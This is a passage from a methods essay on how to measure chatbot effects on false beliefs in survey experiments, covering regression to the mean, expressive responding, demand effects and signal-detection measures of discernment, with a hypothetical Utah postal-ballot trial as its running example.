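Counting only fully confident answers halved the gap again. This result is harder to interpret, because a strict enough standard will shrink any gap. In a second survey, the researchers required a rating of 10 for the right answer and 0 for every wrong one. On three of the four questions, the share of people who met this standard fell from roughly 20–30% to 2% or less in both camps, so the two camps could barely differ. Across all four questions, confidence scoring didn't reduce the gap. Reporting the whole distribution of certainty is safer than reporting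 a single cut-off.

Naming a party in the question also changes people's answers. In a 2012 survey, Shen and colleagues asked how unemployment had changed since the 2010 midterms. One version of the question mentioned Republicans winning back Congress, and the other mentioned Democrats keeping the Senate. The partisan gap was about 16 points wider with the Democratic version. The effect persists even when people can see the figures. Roush and Sood (2026), in *An Unclear Gap*, showed people small declines in unemployment and inflation and asked whether things had got better, stayed about the same or got worse. On a 100-point scale, ratings were between 5 and 10 points lower when the question mentioned the opposing party. Both sides knew the numbers but disagreed about what counts as "better", so a trial of factual beliefs should avoid words like this.

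### A fall of 10.5 points with no treatment

Suppose that Utah voters' ratings of the postal ballot claim average 40, and that ratings taken two weeks apart, with no chatbot in between, have a correlation of 0.7. (A correlation of 1 would mean that the first rating predicts the second perfectly, and 0 that it is no help.) A researcher who wants to study believers recruits only voters who gave a first rating of 75. If the average and spread of all voters' ratings stay the same, the expected second rating of this group is

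40 + 0.7 × (75 − 40) = 64.5

Their average falls by 10.5 points although nothing has happened to them. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. A rating reflects a lasting opinion plus whatever came to mind at that moment. Most voters' lasting opinions are below 75, so a group selected at 75 contains more people whose first rating was unusually high for them than unusually low.

A correlation of 0.7 between repeated belief ratings is realistic. *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths (2025)*, a trial of AI conversations about misconceptions in psychology, reports an average correlation of 0.733 over ten days for ratings from 0 to 100. The researchers asked participants to elaborate on the misconception they had rated highest. Choosing the highest rating selects ratings that happened to be high that day, and chatbot trials that recruit people for their political beliefs have the same problem.

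A control group corrects for regression to the mean if the researcher selects the voters first and randomises them afterwards. Both groups' averages would then fall by 10.5 points even without the chatbot. If the treatment group ends at 58.5 and the control group at 64.5, the chatbot's effect is −6 points. Comparing the treatment group's scores before and after would give −16.5, almost three times as much. A control group of voters who weren't selected in the same way wouldn't help, because regression to the mean wouldn't lower their average.

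Voters who start at 10 are likely to drift up, to 40 + 0.7 × (10 − 40) = 19. Without a control group, a chatbot that has no effect would therefore appear to correct believers and mislead sceptics, and its apparent effect would be largest among people with the most extreme beliefs.

The same arithmetic may explain part of Graham's result. With an average of 40, the answers of voters who are certain the false claim is true fall from 100 to 82, while those of voters who are certain it is false rise only from 0 to 12. When most people lean towards the truth, wrong answers start further from the average and so move further back towards it. This probably isn't the whole explanation, since correct answers were also more stable on the foreign aid question, which most people got wrong.

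### Asking about the same claim twice

People tend to rate a statement as more likely to be true if they have come across it before, even when it is false. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect and have reproduced it many times since the 1970s. The usual explanation is that familiar sentences are easier to take in, and people mistake that ease for a sign of truth. Asking the first belief question in a trial may therefore slightly raise belief by itself.

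Both groups read that question, so its direct effect cancels out when the researcher compares them. But a chatbot may restate the false claim several times while rebutting it, whereas the control group talks about cooking. If this repetition strengthens belief in the claim, that is part of the chatbot's effect and belongs in the estimate. It may also show up more strongly later, if people forget the rebuttal and remember the claim.

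Researchers can't learn from the trial how the chatbot would affect voters who had never heard the claim, because the first question introduced every participant to it. To find out, they can skip that question for a random quarter of participants. In the control group, the difference in final ratings between people who rated the claim twice and people who rated it once shows the effect of asking the first question. If the chatbot's effect also differs between people who were asked the first question and people who weren't, the question changed how people responded to the conversation.

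Skipping the first belief rating for everyone would make the estimated effect much less precise. If the two ratings have a correlation of 0.7, adjusting for the first removes 0.7², or 49%, of the variance in the second. This improves precision about as much as doubling the number of participants.

People might also remember their first answer and repeat it to look consistent, but this seems to be a minor problem. PPC Land, a trade publication, reports on Harvard research in which people answered the same question twice, moments apart. Average instability across 53 surveys was 23%, and none of the 9,472 respondents in a separate dataset mentioned noticing a repeated question. Because answers are this unstable, one voter's switch from "true" to "false" after a conversation is very weak evidence that the chatbot changed the voter's belief.

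### What a chatbot trial should ask

Cruz and colleagues recommend showing people both versions of a claim and asking which is more likely to be true. For the Utah trial, the choices could be:

- Utah officials check who sent a postal ballot before they count it.
- Utah officials count postal ballots without checking who sent them.
- I don't know.

Voters who choose one of the two statements then say how sure they are, from 50% to 100%. The researcher can convert the answers to the usual 0-to-100 scale of belief in the false statement. Someone 80% sure of the false statement scores 80, and someone 80% sure of the true one scores 20. "Don't know" counts as 50 in the averages, but the researcher also reports it separately. The introduction should say that it is fine not to know and ask people not to look anything up. Graham's short training exercise could come before the first question, and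 the order of the two statements should vary at random.

A drawback of this format is that it suggests to everyone that officials might check the sender, which some voters wouldn't have thought of. But both groups see the same suggestion, and the format largely removes the tendency to agree.

Recording certainty helps because very different changes can produce the same average. Each row below would lower the treatment group's average by six points compared with the control group:

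| Change caused by the chatbot | Effect on the average | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of voters go from 90 to 30 | 0.10 × −60 = −6 | Apparently firm beliefs reversed |
| 30% go from 60 to 40 | 0.30 × −20 = −6 | Weak guesses switched sides |
| 30% go from 90 to 70 | 0.30 × −20 = −6 | The same belief, held less confidently |

To tell these apart, the researcher compares how many voters in each group end up confidently wrong, leaning towards the false claim, unsure, leaning towards the truth or confidently right. Some voters change their answers without any influence from the chatbot, so counting individual switches requires a control group. If 12% of control voters switch between "false" and "true", only switching above 12% in the treatment group is due to the chatbot.

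Asking voters again a week or two later shows how firm their new answers are. In Graham's surveys, people who were certain and right about a disputed topic later gave their answer a probability of about 0.93. If voters who are certain after the conversation that Utah checks its ballots later give that answer a probability closer to 0.75, many of them were still guessing.

The researcher can also ask a random subset of voters how they arrived at their answer. A voter who replies that officials compare the signature has learnt how the check works, whereas one who replies that the chatbot seemed sure of itself may change their answer back when somebody else sounds just as sure.

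## Whether people report what they believe

Even a well-worded question works only if voters answer it honestly. A voter in Utah might rate the false claim at 90 just to show dislike of postal voting. Another might rate it at 10 because a chatbot has just spent ten minutes arguing against it and the researchers seem to want a low number. Political scientists have mostly found both problems to be modest, but nearly all their evidence comes from surveys without a chatbot, and a conversation could make either problem worse.

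### Misreporting or biased reasoning

Expressive responding means giving survey answers that are more partisan than the respondent's perceptions. For example, a Republican whose friends have all found work easily might answer that unemployment is rising under a Democratic president.

A survey respondent who opposes the president might say unemployment is rising for either of two reasons. He may be misreporting deliberately because he wants the survey to make the president look bad, even though he thinks unemployment is probably falling. Or he may be making a congenial inference, in which he doesn't know the unemployment rate and guesses in a way that suits his party. The first thing that comes to mind is that the president is doing a bad job. If he had tried harder to be accurate, he might have considered how his friends were faring.

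Both explanations imply that surveys exaggerate how far partisanship distorts the information people remember. They differ on what happens outside the survey. People who misreport still hold the correct belief and can act on it, whereas people who reason in a biased way may also do so in conversation or when voting, so their survey answers could be a fair guide to what they would conclude there.

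The difference also matters for a chatbot trial, because a conversation might stop voters from misreporting their beliefs without changing them. It might instead make voters think more carefully about what they already know, which would change their judgement, though perhaps only until the end of the survey.

### How researchers look for it

Researchers usually give a random part of the sample a reason to answer more sincerely, then see whether Democrats' and Republicans' answers move closer together. The last column of the table gives the average reduction in the gap between the parties, in points on a 0–100 scale, from a pooled analysis of American studies.

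| Technique | What researchers do | Main weakness | Reduction in gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment for correct answers | Offer money for each right answer | People may look up the answer or guess what the researchers think is right | About 6 points |
| Honesty request | Ask people to answer truthfully, or to pledge that they will | Easy to ignore | About 2 points |
| Asking the unasked question | First let people say what they may really want to say, such as that they dislike the president | The extra question may bring new considerations to mind | About 2 points |
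| List experiment | Ask how many statements on a list people agree with, and add the sensitive claim to the list for a random group | Very imprecise | None detected |
| Implausible answer | Ask something to which everyone can see the answer | Works only if nobody could sincerely get it wrong | Used only for one controversy |
| Check against records | Compare answers about behaviour with official files | No file records beliefs | Used in one study |

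The implausible-answer technique gives the clearest evidence of misreporting. Brian Schaffner and Samantha Luks showed people photographs of the crowds at Barack Obama's and Donald Trump's inaugurations and asked which was larger. Trump had claimed that his was, but the photographs plainly showed that Obama's was. About 15% of Republicans picked the smaller crowd, compared with 4% of Democrats. If the 4% were mostly careless, roughly 11% of Republicans gave an answer they could see was wrong.

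After Republican politicians attacked voting by mail in 2020, researchers asked registered voters in Florida how they usually voted and checked the answers against records. A sizeable share of the Republicans who usually voted by mail said they usually voted in person. Some may have misremembered, but the result suggests that voters in the Utah trial could also misreport.

Payment has the largest average effect of the widely used techniques, but it can reduce both misreporting and biased reasoning, so a smaller gap doesn't show which one payment reduced. Researchers can try to separate the two by mentioning the money only after people have read the question. By then people have probably reasoned their way to an answer, so the payment mainly affects whether they report it. This works only for the first question, because people then expect to be paid for the rest.

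### How large it is

The pooled analysis covers the raw data from 44 studies, which tested 52 treatments designed to reduce expressive responding. In the control groups, the average Democrat and the average Republican were about 19% of the response scale apart. The treatments reduced this gap by roughly a quarter, to about 14% of the scale. Payment reduced the gap by about a third.

The true share may be higher, since some treatments are probably too weak to remove all expressive responding. But researchers chose these questions because they suspected partisan bias. Even so, Democrats' and Republicans' average answers were correlated across these questions, at 0.81 in the control groups and 0.86 with the treatments.

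The data don't clearly favour either explanation. Both predict more expressive responding among strong partisans, who care more about their side, and among educated people, who are more likely to know which answer helps it. The analysis found little sign that expressive responding was more common among strong partisans, and no sign that it was more common among educated people. Researchers therefore can't solve the problem by excluding strong partisans from a trial.

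### Belief that the 2020 election was stolen

Many commentators suspected that Republicans who told pollsters that fraud had decided the 2020 presidential election were just showing support for Trump. Graham and Yair (2022), in *Expressive Responding and Trump’s Big Lie*, tested this with several techniques in four surveys.

Asking Republicans to answer honestly made little difference to how strongly they said they believed that Joe Biden won only because of fraud. On a 0–100 scale, a simple request lowered their average by 0.5 points. A stronger request, with a reminder that people sometimes choose answers they don't believe, raised it by 1.9. Neither change was statistically significant. Letting people first say that electing Biden was the wrong decision raised the average by 0.8.

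The list experiment estimated that 52.7% of Republicans believed the claim, compared with 55.0% who endorsed it when asked directly. The difference of 2.3 points has a standard error of 5.0, so the 95% interval runs from about −7 to +12 points. The experiment found no insincerity, but it couldn't rule out a substantial amount. At the upper end of the interval, more than a fifth of the Republicans who endorsed the claim when asked directly would have been insincere.

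Graham and Yair let people bet on a future event instead of paying them for the "correct" answer about fraud, because a respondent who distrusts the researchers would have to choose between their own view and what the researchers probably think. In November 2020, Trump's allies were predicting that evidence of fraud would keep him in office. Of the Republicans in the survey, 26.6% predicted that he would be president on 21 January. When the same people chose a ticket for a $100 draw that would pay out only if the candidate they picked was president on that date, 20.9% chose Trump. About four fifths of the original predictions therefore seem to have been sincere.

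In July 2021, there was a rumour that Trump would return to the presidency by the end of August. Among Republicans, 14.9% of those with no money at stake predicted that he would, as did 14.5% of a separate random group with a $500 draw at stake. When the first group then got the chance to bet, its figure fell to 13.8%, which suggests that more than 90% of those who had predicted his return were sincere.

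These bets measure a related but different belief, since a person can think fraud decided the election without expecting the courts to reverse it. People can also sincerely report a belief they aren't certain of. About half the people who endorsed the fraud claim were confident, and the others thought it was probably true.

Fahey (2022), in *The Big Lie*, got similar results from about 1,500 Republicans, who chose between true and false versions of several claims. A pledge to answer accurately didn't significantly reduce endorsement of any false election claim. Another group first said whether America would be better off with Trump still president, which was meant to let them express their support and then answer the factual questions more honestly. They were 8 points more likely to say that left-wing protesters had led the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021. Perhaps the extra question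 reminded people of their political loyalties.

### What a smaller gap shows

Malka and Adelman (2022), in *Expressive Survey Responding*, call the evidence of insincerity on divisive political questions "limited and ambiguous". They also object to treating a smaller partisan gap as proof that people knew the truth all along. In their view, people often use factual claims as interchangeable justifications for stable loyalties.

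Suppose a payment leads a Utah voter to concede that officials check who sent each ballot. The voter may then complain that ballots get lost in the mail instead. They may never have had a settled belief about the check, and may have denied it only until doing so could cost them a dollar.

Even so, a trial of factual beliefs has to measure who accepts the claim. A voter who doesn't believe that Utah leaves ballots unchecked shouldn't count as misinformed just because they vote like someone who believes it.

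### What expressive responding does to a trial

A voter's reported rating can be written as the rating they sincerely hold plus an expressive part. When researchers subtract the control group's average from the treatment group's, they get

effect on reports = effect on belief + (expression in treatment group − expression in control group)

If the expressive part is the same in both groups, it cancels out. The trial then overstates how many people believe the claim but correctly estimates the chatbot's effect. A bias appears only if the conversation changes how much people exaggerate. In each row of this invented example, the chatbot truly lowers belief by six points:

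| | Control group: belief + expression | Treatment group: belief + expression | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expression doesn't change | 32 + 5 = 37 | 26 + 5 = 31 | −6 |
| The chatbot annoys voters, who exaggerate more | 32 + 5 = 37 | 26 + 9 = 35 | −2 |
| Voters feel less free to exaggerate | 32 + 5 = 37 | 26 + 1 = 27 | −10 |

The pattern in the third row could occur without any social pressure. In a conversation about postal ballots, voters can say what they dislike about postal voting, so they may feel less need to express it through the rating. Voters in the control group, who chat about cooking, don't get that chance.

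The pooled analysis suggests how large this bias could be. A typical treatment narrowed the gap between the parties by nearly 5 points, or about 2.4 points per party if both moved equally. If a chatbot conversation had the same effect, and every participant belonged to the party the false claim favors, belief would appear to fall by about 2.4 points without anyone changing their mind. In a sample with equal numbers from both parties, the two shifts would roughly cancel out in the overall average but would still distort the separate results for Democrats and Republicans.

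Some people may also give the same answer whatever they believe. Suppose 20% of voters always rate the claim at 100. If the chatbot lowers everyone's belief by 10 points, only the other 80% report the change, and the measured effect is 0.8 × 10 = 8 points.

Insincere answers can create a false difference between parties. If 30% of Republicans and 10% of Democrats always answer insincerely, the same 10-point change in belief appears as 7 points among Republicans and 9 among Democrats. A researcher might conclude that Republicans resist correction more.

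### Answering to please the researchers

A demand effect is a change in people's answers caused by their guesses about what the researchers want or expect. *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments* (Mummolo and Peterson, 2018) tested for it by repeating five well-known experiments with more than 12,000 people. In one, people read about a white supremacist group that wanted to hold a rally, and some versions of the article emphasised free speech. The researchers told a random part of the sample what result they expected. If people change their answers to help researchers, the expected effect should have been larger in this group.

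It wasn't, even though telling people the hypothesis made them more likely to identify it afterwards. The researchers then offered some people an extra $0.25 for answers that supported the hypothesis. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks, the bonus increased the effect by 14 points in one experiment and by a borderline 5 points in another. It made no detectable difference in samples from the survey company Qualtrics.

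Mummolo and Peterson also found that people who had correctly guessed the purpose of one experiment showed an effect about six points larger in the next. This difference wasn't statistically significant, but if it were real and entirely due to demand, it would inflate an average effect by two to three points. That would matter little for an effect of 18 points, but it could account for up to half of the six-point effect in the Utah trial.

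Gaurav Sood offers another explanation, discussed in *hey participants in survey experiments arent paying attention* (2019): people may fail to help the researchers because they aren't reading closely. Mummolo and Peterson found signs of this themselves, since many people couldn't identify the hypothesis minutes after reading it. If inattention is the reason, people's failure to help is less reassuring for a chatbot trial, because somebody who has just exchanged several messages about postal ballots has probably noticed the topic and which side the chatbot was on.

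de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2019), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, tried to provoke demand effects deliberately. About 19,000 people did standard tasks from economics experiments, such as sharing money with a stranger. Some read that the researchers expected participants to do more than they normally would, and others that the researchers expected them to do less. On average, the two groups' behaviour differed by only 0.13 standard deviations. When the researchers instead said that "you will do us a favor" by doing more, or less, the difference was 0.6 standard deviations.

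So people can respond strongly to a blatant request, but the hints found in ordinary experiments probably matter much less. A recent review, *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?* (de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2026), likewise concludes that good design is normally enough to deal with demand effects and that their potential impact is limited.

### Why a persuasive chatbot may be more exposed

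Demand effects occur when participants shift their answers to please the researchers. As de Quidt and colleagues show, these effects, like expressive responding, don't change the difference between the groups if both groups shift equally. Equal shifts are unlikely in a typical chatbot trial, because the treatment group hears several arguments against a claim and then immediately rates it again, while the control group hears nothing that suggests which rating the researchers would prefer.

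Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, measured how much people noticed a chatbot trying to persuade them. One group had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. They rated it 1.55 standard deviations higher on "trying to persuade" than the control group rated a chat about autumn. Another group spent eight weeks using an assistant that slipped such arguments into everyday conversations. They noticed the persuasion far less, with a difference of 0.13 standard deviations.

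The open conversation changed attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations, and the eight weeks of hidden persuasion changed them by 0.034. Demand effects could explain part of this gap, since people in the open conversation answered the same questions just before and just after it. A more ordinary explanation could be that people with the hidden treatment read less about basic income. Four in ten of them never saw it mentioned, and the sentences naming it came to a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

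A test from the same project suggests that participants weren't answering only out of politeness. When they discussed social media with an assistant that favoured it, their attitudes moved by 0.17 standard deviations, and the effect was still 0.10 three weeks later.

*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on false beliefs. As in the trials after the Trump and Kirk shootings, participants rated a belief they had named themselves before and after a chatbot argued against it. Belief fell by 10.9 points in the standard version and by 9.1 points when the researchers told participants beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds. If participants had lowered their ratings out of a wish to please, the announcement should have increased the drop. The estimated drop was smaller, although the data are still compatible with an increase of up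 to about 2.5 points.

In another version, the chatbot tried to persuade people without evidence or reasoned argument, but still told them the theory was false. Belief fell by only 3.8 points. These participants could see just as easily that they were meant to doubt the theory, so a wish to please probably doesn't explain most of the standard effect. The test is imperfect because people may be more willing to give way politely when the chatbot has offered a good reason.

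Other experiments found that warnings weaken persuasion. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that disclosing a chatbot's persuasive intent made the chatbot less persuasive among 1,500 participants. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) found that warning participants before a similar conversation helped protect them against persuasion.

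These results count against the idea that people simply give a chatbot the answer it argues for, but they don't rule out demand effects, because a warning also gives people a reason to distrust the arguments. If distrust lowers the effect by five points and politeness raises it by two, the effect still falls by three. The researchers may also want a different answer from the one the chatbot argues for, and someone who reads a warning about manipulation might reasonably conclude that the researchers hope they will resist.

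Asking the same question before and after a treatment could add to the problem by drawing attention to the change. An influential 2021 article by Clifford, Sheagley and Piston largely dismissed this worry and recommended such designs whenever possible. But *repeated measure designs in survey experiments* points out that their conclusion rests on six experiments, all with convenience samples of fairly experienced survey-takers. The first rating is still worth keeping because it adds precision.

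### Paying for accuracy after a conversation

Payment seems to reduce expressive responding the most, but offering every voter a dollar for the right answer at the end of the Utah trial could make the chatbot look more persuasive than it is.

Voters in the treatment group have just heard an answer from a chatbot that the researchers supplied. Even if they don't believe it, they may guess that the researchers will count it as correct. Suppose 100 of them believed the false claim beforehand, and the conversation persuaded 30. If 20 of the other 70 repeat the chatbot's answer to earn the payment for a correct response, the trial counts 50 people as corrected. The control group hasn't heard the chatbot's answer, so comparing the two groups doesn't remove the extra 20.

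Payment also encourages people to look up answers. This does limited harm when researchers compare Democrats with Republicans, because both parties' answers become more accurate and much of the change cancels out. In a chatbot trial, the control group has more to gain from searching, since the treatment group has already heard an answer. If many control voters look up the answer, the chatbot will seem less effective than it is. This bias runs in the opposite direction to the first, but the two may not be equal in size.

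A bet on the future avoids part of the problem. After the next election, Utah will report how many postal ballots it rejected because of their signatures, and voters could bet on that number. Someone who thinks officials never check signatures should bet on a number near zero. But the chatbot might have mentioned the figure for the last election, and a voter who thinks officials invent their statistics could bet on a high number while still believing the false claim. Bets are therefore better as an extra check on a random part of the sample than as the main measure.

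### Checks that suit a chatbot trial

The simplest check is to ask participants to answer honestly. This costs almost nothing and doesn't suggest which answer is right. Researchers can make the request to a random half of each group just before the final rating. If the chatbot's effect is −6 points without the request and −5.5 with it, the comparison gives little sign that insincerity matters, although a request this weak can't rule it out.

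Researchers can also ask everyone in the first survey whether they favour postal voting, so that voters can express their general view. Asking just before the final rating is riskier, as Fahey's result shows.

List experiments would need too many participants. In Graham and Yair's survey, nearly four times as many Republicans took the list version as answered the direct question, but the list estimate's standard error was still almost twice as large. By that comparison, a list experiment would need about twelve times as many people as a direct question to be equally precise.

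For demand effects, researchers can adapt the method of de Quidt and colleagues. After the conversation, some voters in each group read that the researchers expect lower ratings than usual, and others that they expect higher ones. With invented numbers:

| | Researchers expect lower ratings | No statement | Researchers expect higher ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment group | 30 | 31 | 33 |
| Control group | 36 | 37 | 38 |

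The largest effect compatible with these averages is 30 − 38 = −8 points, and the smallest is 33 − 36 = −3. If any hidden demand effect is weaker than the one these statements produce, the true effect lies between these limits, apart from sampling error. If the range had included zero, demand alone could have explained the result. Only a few hundred voters in each group need to see the statements, but smaller groups give less precise limits.

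Researchers can also ask people to guess the purpose of a study and see whether good guessers respond more to the chatbot. The guess should be about a different study, because the chatbot conversation can affect guesses about its own purpose. Mummolo and Peterson used guesses about an earlier, separate experiment, so the later treatment couldn't influence them.

The questionnaire can include a question that the chatbot never answered directly, such as what happens to a Utah ballot if a neighbour signs the envelope. A voter who only wants to please the researchers can repeat the chatbot's statement that officials check who sent each ballot, but they need to understand how the check works to answer the new question.

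## Telling better judgement from general doubt

Even when voters answer sincerely, a lower rating for a false claim doesn't show that they have become better at judging claims. A conversation about postal ballots might lower the rating by teaching Utah voters how the signature check works, or by making them doubt everything they hear about elections, including true claims.

### What studies of false claims alone miss

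Many studies measure belief in false statements without measuring how well people tell them from true ones. *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation* combines 42 studies of inoculation, which is meant to prepare people for misinformation before they see it. Of these studies, 31 reported belief in misinformation and 26 reported belief in real information, but only 12 reported how well people told the two apart.

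Suppose three groups of Utah voters each talk to a different chatbot, then rate equal numbers of true and false statements about postal voting. With invented averages:

| | False items | True items | True minus false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control group | 37 | 64 | 27 |
| Chatbot A explains the procedure | 31 | 64 | 33 |
| Chatbot B makes voters doubt everything | 31 | 58 | 27 |
| Chatbot C makes voters doubt true statements most | 31 | 52 | 21 |

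A study with only false claims would show the same six-point improvement for all three chatbots, although only chatbot A helped voters tell true claims from false ones.

Guay and colleagues argue that such studies implicitly treat belief in true statements as unimportant. But rejecting a true statement often means holding a false belief. For example, a person who doesn't accept that a vaccine works may well believe that it doesn't. People also see far more true news than false, so making them slightly more suspicious of everything can do more harm than good. When Guay and colleagues reanalysed seven recent studies, they found some treatments that lowered ratings of true headlines as much as ratings of false ones.

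### Estimating the effect on discernment

The last column of the table gives each group's discernment. To estimate a treatment's effect on it, researchers usually run a regression in which each row of data is one person's rating of one item:

rating = a + b × treated + g × true + d × (treated × true) + error

Here "treated" is 1 for people in the treatment group and 0 for the control group, and "true" is 1 for true items and 0 for false ones. The four coefficients then have simple meanings:

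- a is the control group's average rating of false items.
- b is the treatment's effect on false items.
- g is the control group's discernment.
- d is the treatment's effect on discernment.

The effect on true items is b + d. For chatbot B, b is −6 and d is 0, so belief in true items also fell by six points. The standard errors should again allow for correlated ratings.

Guay and colleagues recommend using d as the main result, then reporting the effects on true and false items separately, because the same value of d can come from very different changes. Discernment rises by six points if a chatbot lowers belief in false items by six and leaves belief in true items unchanged. It also rises by six if the chatbot raises belief in true items by ten and in false items by four. Someone worried about a dangerous rumour would much prefer the first result, because in the second, belief in false items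 increases.

They also accept that some researchers may only want to reduce belief in false claims, whatever happens to true ones. In that case, the researchers should say so before collecting the data.

### How much each kind of error matters

Subtracting average belief in false claims from average belief in true claims treats believing a false claim and rejecting a true one as equally bad. Guay and colleagues ask researchers to state this assumption or choose different weights before they collect data.

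Suppose voters see 90 true claims and 10 false ones, and a chatbot makes them 10 percentage points less likely to accept a false claim and 3 points less likely to accept a true one. Discernment rises by 7 points, but the average voter accepts 1 fewer false claim and 2.7 fewer true ones. The chatbot does more good than harm only if accepting a false claim is more than 2.7 times as harmful as rejecting a true one.

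For some claims, doubting the truth may do less harm than believing a falsehood. But a voter who doubts the correct deadline for returning a ballot can lose their vote just as easily as one who believes a false deadline.

### Separating ability from willingness to believe

Signal detection theory is another way to separate better judgement from general doubt. Psychologists first used it to study how people perceive faint signals. *A Signal-Detection Framework for Misinformation Interventions*, by Gawronski, Nahon and Ng, recommends it for evaluating treatments against misinformation.

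The theory assumes that each statement strikes a person as more or less plausible, and that the person calls it true if its plausibility exceeds some threshold. True statements seem more plausible on average, but the two kinds overlap. If H is the share of true items that people call true, and F is the share of false items that they call true, then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. The result d′ (pronounced "d prime") measures how well people can tell true statements from false ones. The result c measures their threshold for calling a statement true, which is positive if they are generally reluctant to do so and negative if they are generally willing.

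| | H | F | H − F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control group | 70% | 40% | 30 points | 0.78 | −0.14 |
| Treatment group | 60% | 30% | 30 points | 0.78 | +0.14 |
| A very trusting group | 95% | 65% | 30 points | 1.26 | −1.02 |
| A very doubtful group | 19% | 5% | 14 points | 0.77 | +1.26 |

d′ is 0.524 − (−0.253) = 0.777 for the control group and 0.253 − (−0.524) = 0.777 for the treatment group. The treatment reduced belief in false items by 10 points, but of the two measures, only c changed. People became more reluctant to call anything true and no better at telling true from false.

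The simple difference and d′ agree about this treatment, but they can disagree. The very trusting group has the same 30-point difference as the control group but a much higher d′, because a few percentage points near 0% or 100% correspond to a large distance on the bell curve. The very doubtful group has almost the same d′ as the control group, but its simple difference is only 14 points. A treatment that only raised people's thresholds could therefore look harmful when measured by the simple difference and neutral when measured by d′.

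Neither measure is always right. The formula for d′ assumes that the plausibility of true and false items follows bell curves of equal width. If that assumption is wrong, d′ can also change when only the threshold moves.

With ratings from 0 to 100, researchers can avoid this assumption by calculating the chance that a randomly chosen true item gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen false one. A person who guesses scores 50%. The score doesn't change if someone lowers all their ratings but keeps them in the same order. Whichever measure researchers prefer, they should publish H and F, or the average ratings of true and false items, so that readers can calculate the others.

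### Treatments that increase general doubt

*Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (Hoes, Aitken and colleagues, 2024) tested six treatments on 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. Participants saw two posts on an imitation of Facebook, then rated three true and two false statements on a scale from 1 to 4. The table compares the American treatment groups with the control group. A dash means no statistically significant effect.

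| Posts | Belief in false statements | Belief in true statements | Better discernment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-checks that focus on who made the claim | −0.35 | −0.11 | Yes |
| Fact-checks that focus on the claim | −0.37 | – | Yes |
| Tips for spotting fake news | −0.14 | – | No |
| Tips for spotting biased news | – | −0.10 | No |
| News about misinformation | −0.14 | −0.13 | No |
| The same news, noting that misinformation is rare | −0.27 | −0.13 | No |

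Five of the six treatments worked when judged on false statements alone, but only the fact-checks clearly improved discernment. In Poland, four of the six made people more sceptical of true statements, and news about misinformation without the reassuring context made discernment worse. None of the treatments had a significant effect in Hong Kong. Because there were only five statements, the estimates depend heavily on which ones the researchers chose. The "No" entries mean that the effect was unclear, not that it was zero.

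Inoculation games, which teach players the tricks that misinformation relies on, also reduce belief in false news. But Gawronski and colleagues report that a 2023 reanalysis by Modirrousta-Galian and Higham attributed this to players becoming more reluctant to believe news in general, rather than better at telling true from false.

*Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, cites a more recent meta-analysis in which inoculation did improve discernment overall. The statement also suggests that study design may cause some of the general scepticism. If most of the items in a study are false, for example, participants may notice and sensibly become more suspicious.

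*Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries* used true and false statements supporting climate action, and true and false statements favouring delay. An inoculation that encouraged people to think about accuracy made them slightly better at rejecting false arguments for delay. It had no meaningful effect on how they judged the other three kinds of statement, so they hadn't become suspicious of every argument for delay.

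The Utah trial could use the same design by including true statements that reflect badly on postal voting, such as "Some postal ballots arrive too late to be counted". If the chatbot lowers belief in these statements as well as in the false claim, it may have made voters think better of postal voting without making them better informed.

### Whether people believe too much or too little

General doubt does more damage if people already doubt too much, as the review *Debunking Three Myths About Misinformation* argues they do. According to the review, people are quite good at telling true from false, but they are much more prone to doubt true information that conflicts with their beliefs than to accept false information that fits those beliefs. Pfänder and Altay's meta-analysis also found excess doubt, although part of it may come from false headlines that were easy to spot.

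The right amount of doubt also depends on how common false claims are. In signal detection theory, the threshold that leads to the fewest mistakes is

c = ln(share of false claims ÷ share of true claims) ÷ d′

If half of all claims are false, this gives c = 0. If only one in ten is false, someone with the control group's d′ of 0.78 should have a threshold of ln(0.1 ÷ 0.9) ÷ 0.78, or about −2.8. They would make the fewest mistakes by believing nearly everything, including about 99% of the false claims. Outside the survey, this would be a reasonable policy for someone who can't reliably tell the claims apart and considers both kinds of mistake equally bad, although it would look very gullible in a survey where half the items are false.

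A survey can't easily show whether voters are too gullible in everyday life, but it can show more reliably whether a chatbot raised or lowered their threshold for believing a claim.

A higher threshold for accepting or sharing claims doesn't guarantee better judgement. Gawronski and colleagues describe a study in which Americans were more reluctant to share political claims than to call them true. They were good at judging which claims were true, but they were about as willing to share false claims as true ones.

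### Fact-checks from an early ChatGPT

DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, tested how both kinds of error affect belief. In January 2023, they asked ChatGPT, then running a version of GPT-3.5, whether each of 40 political headlines was likely to be true. Half were true and half were false. About half of the 2,159 American participants in the experiment said whether they believed each headline, and the others said whether they would share it.

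One group had to see ChatGPT's answer below each headline, while a control group saw only the headlines. The table shows how the answers changed the share of people who believed each kind of headline.

| Headline and ChatGPT's answer | Number of headlines | Change in belief |
|---|---|---|
| True, called true | 3 | Not significant |
| True, unsure | 13 | Not significant |
| True, called false | 4 | −12.8 points |
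| False, called false | 18 | Not significant |
| False, unsure | 2 | +9.1 points |

ChatGPT correctly identified 90% of the false headlines but only 15% of the true ones. It called 20% of the true headlines false and was unsure about the other 65%. A test with only false headlines would have made it look like an excellent fact-checker.

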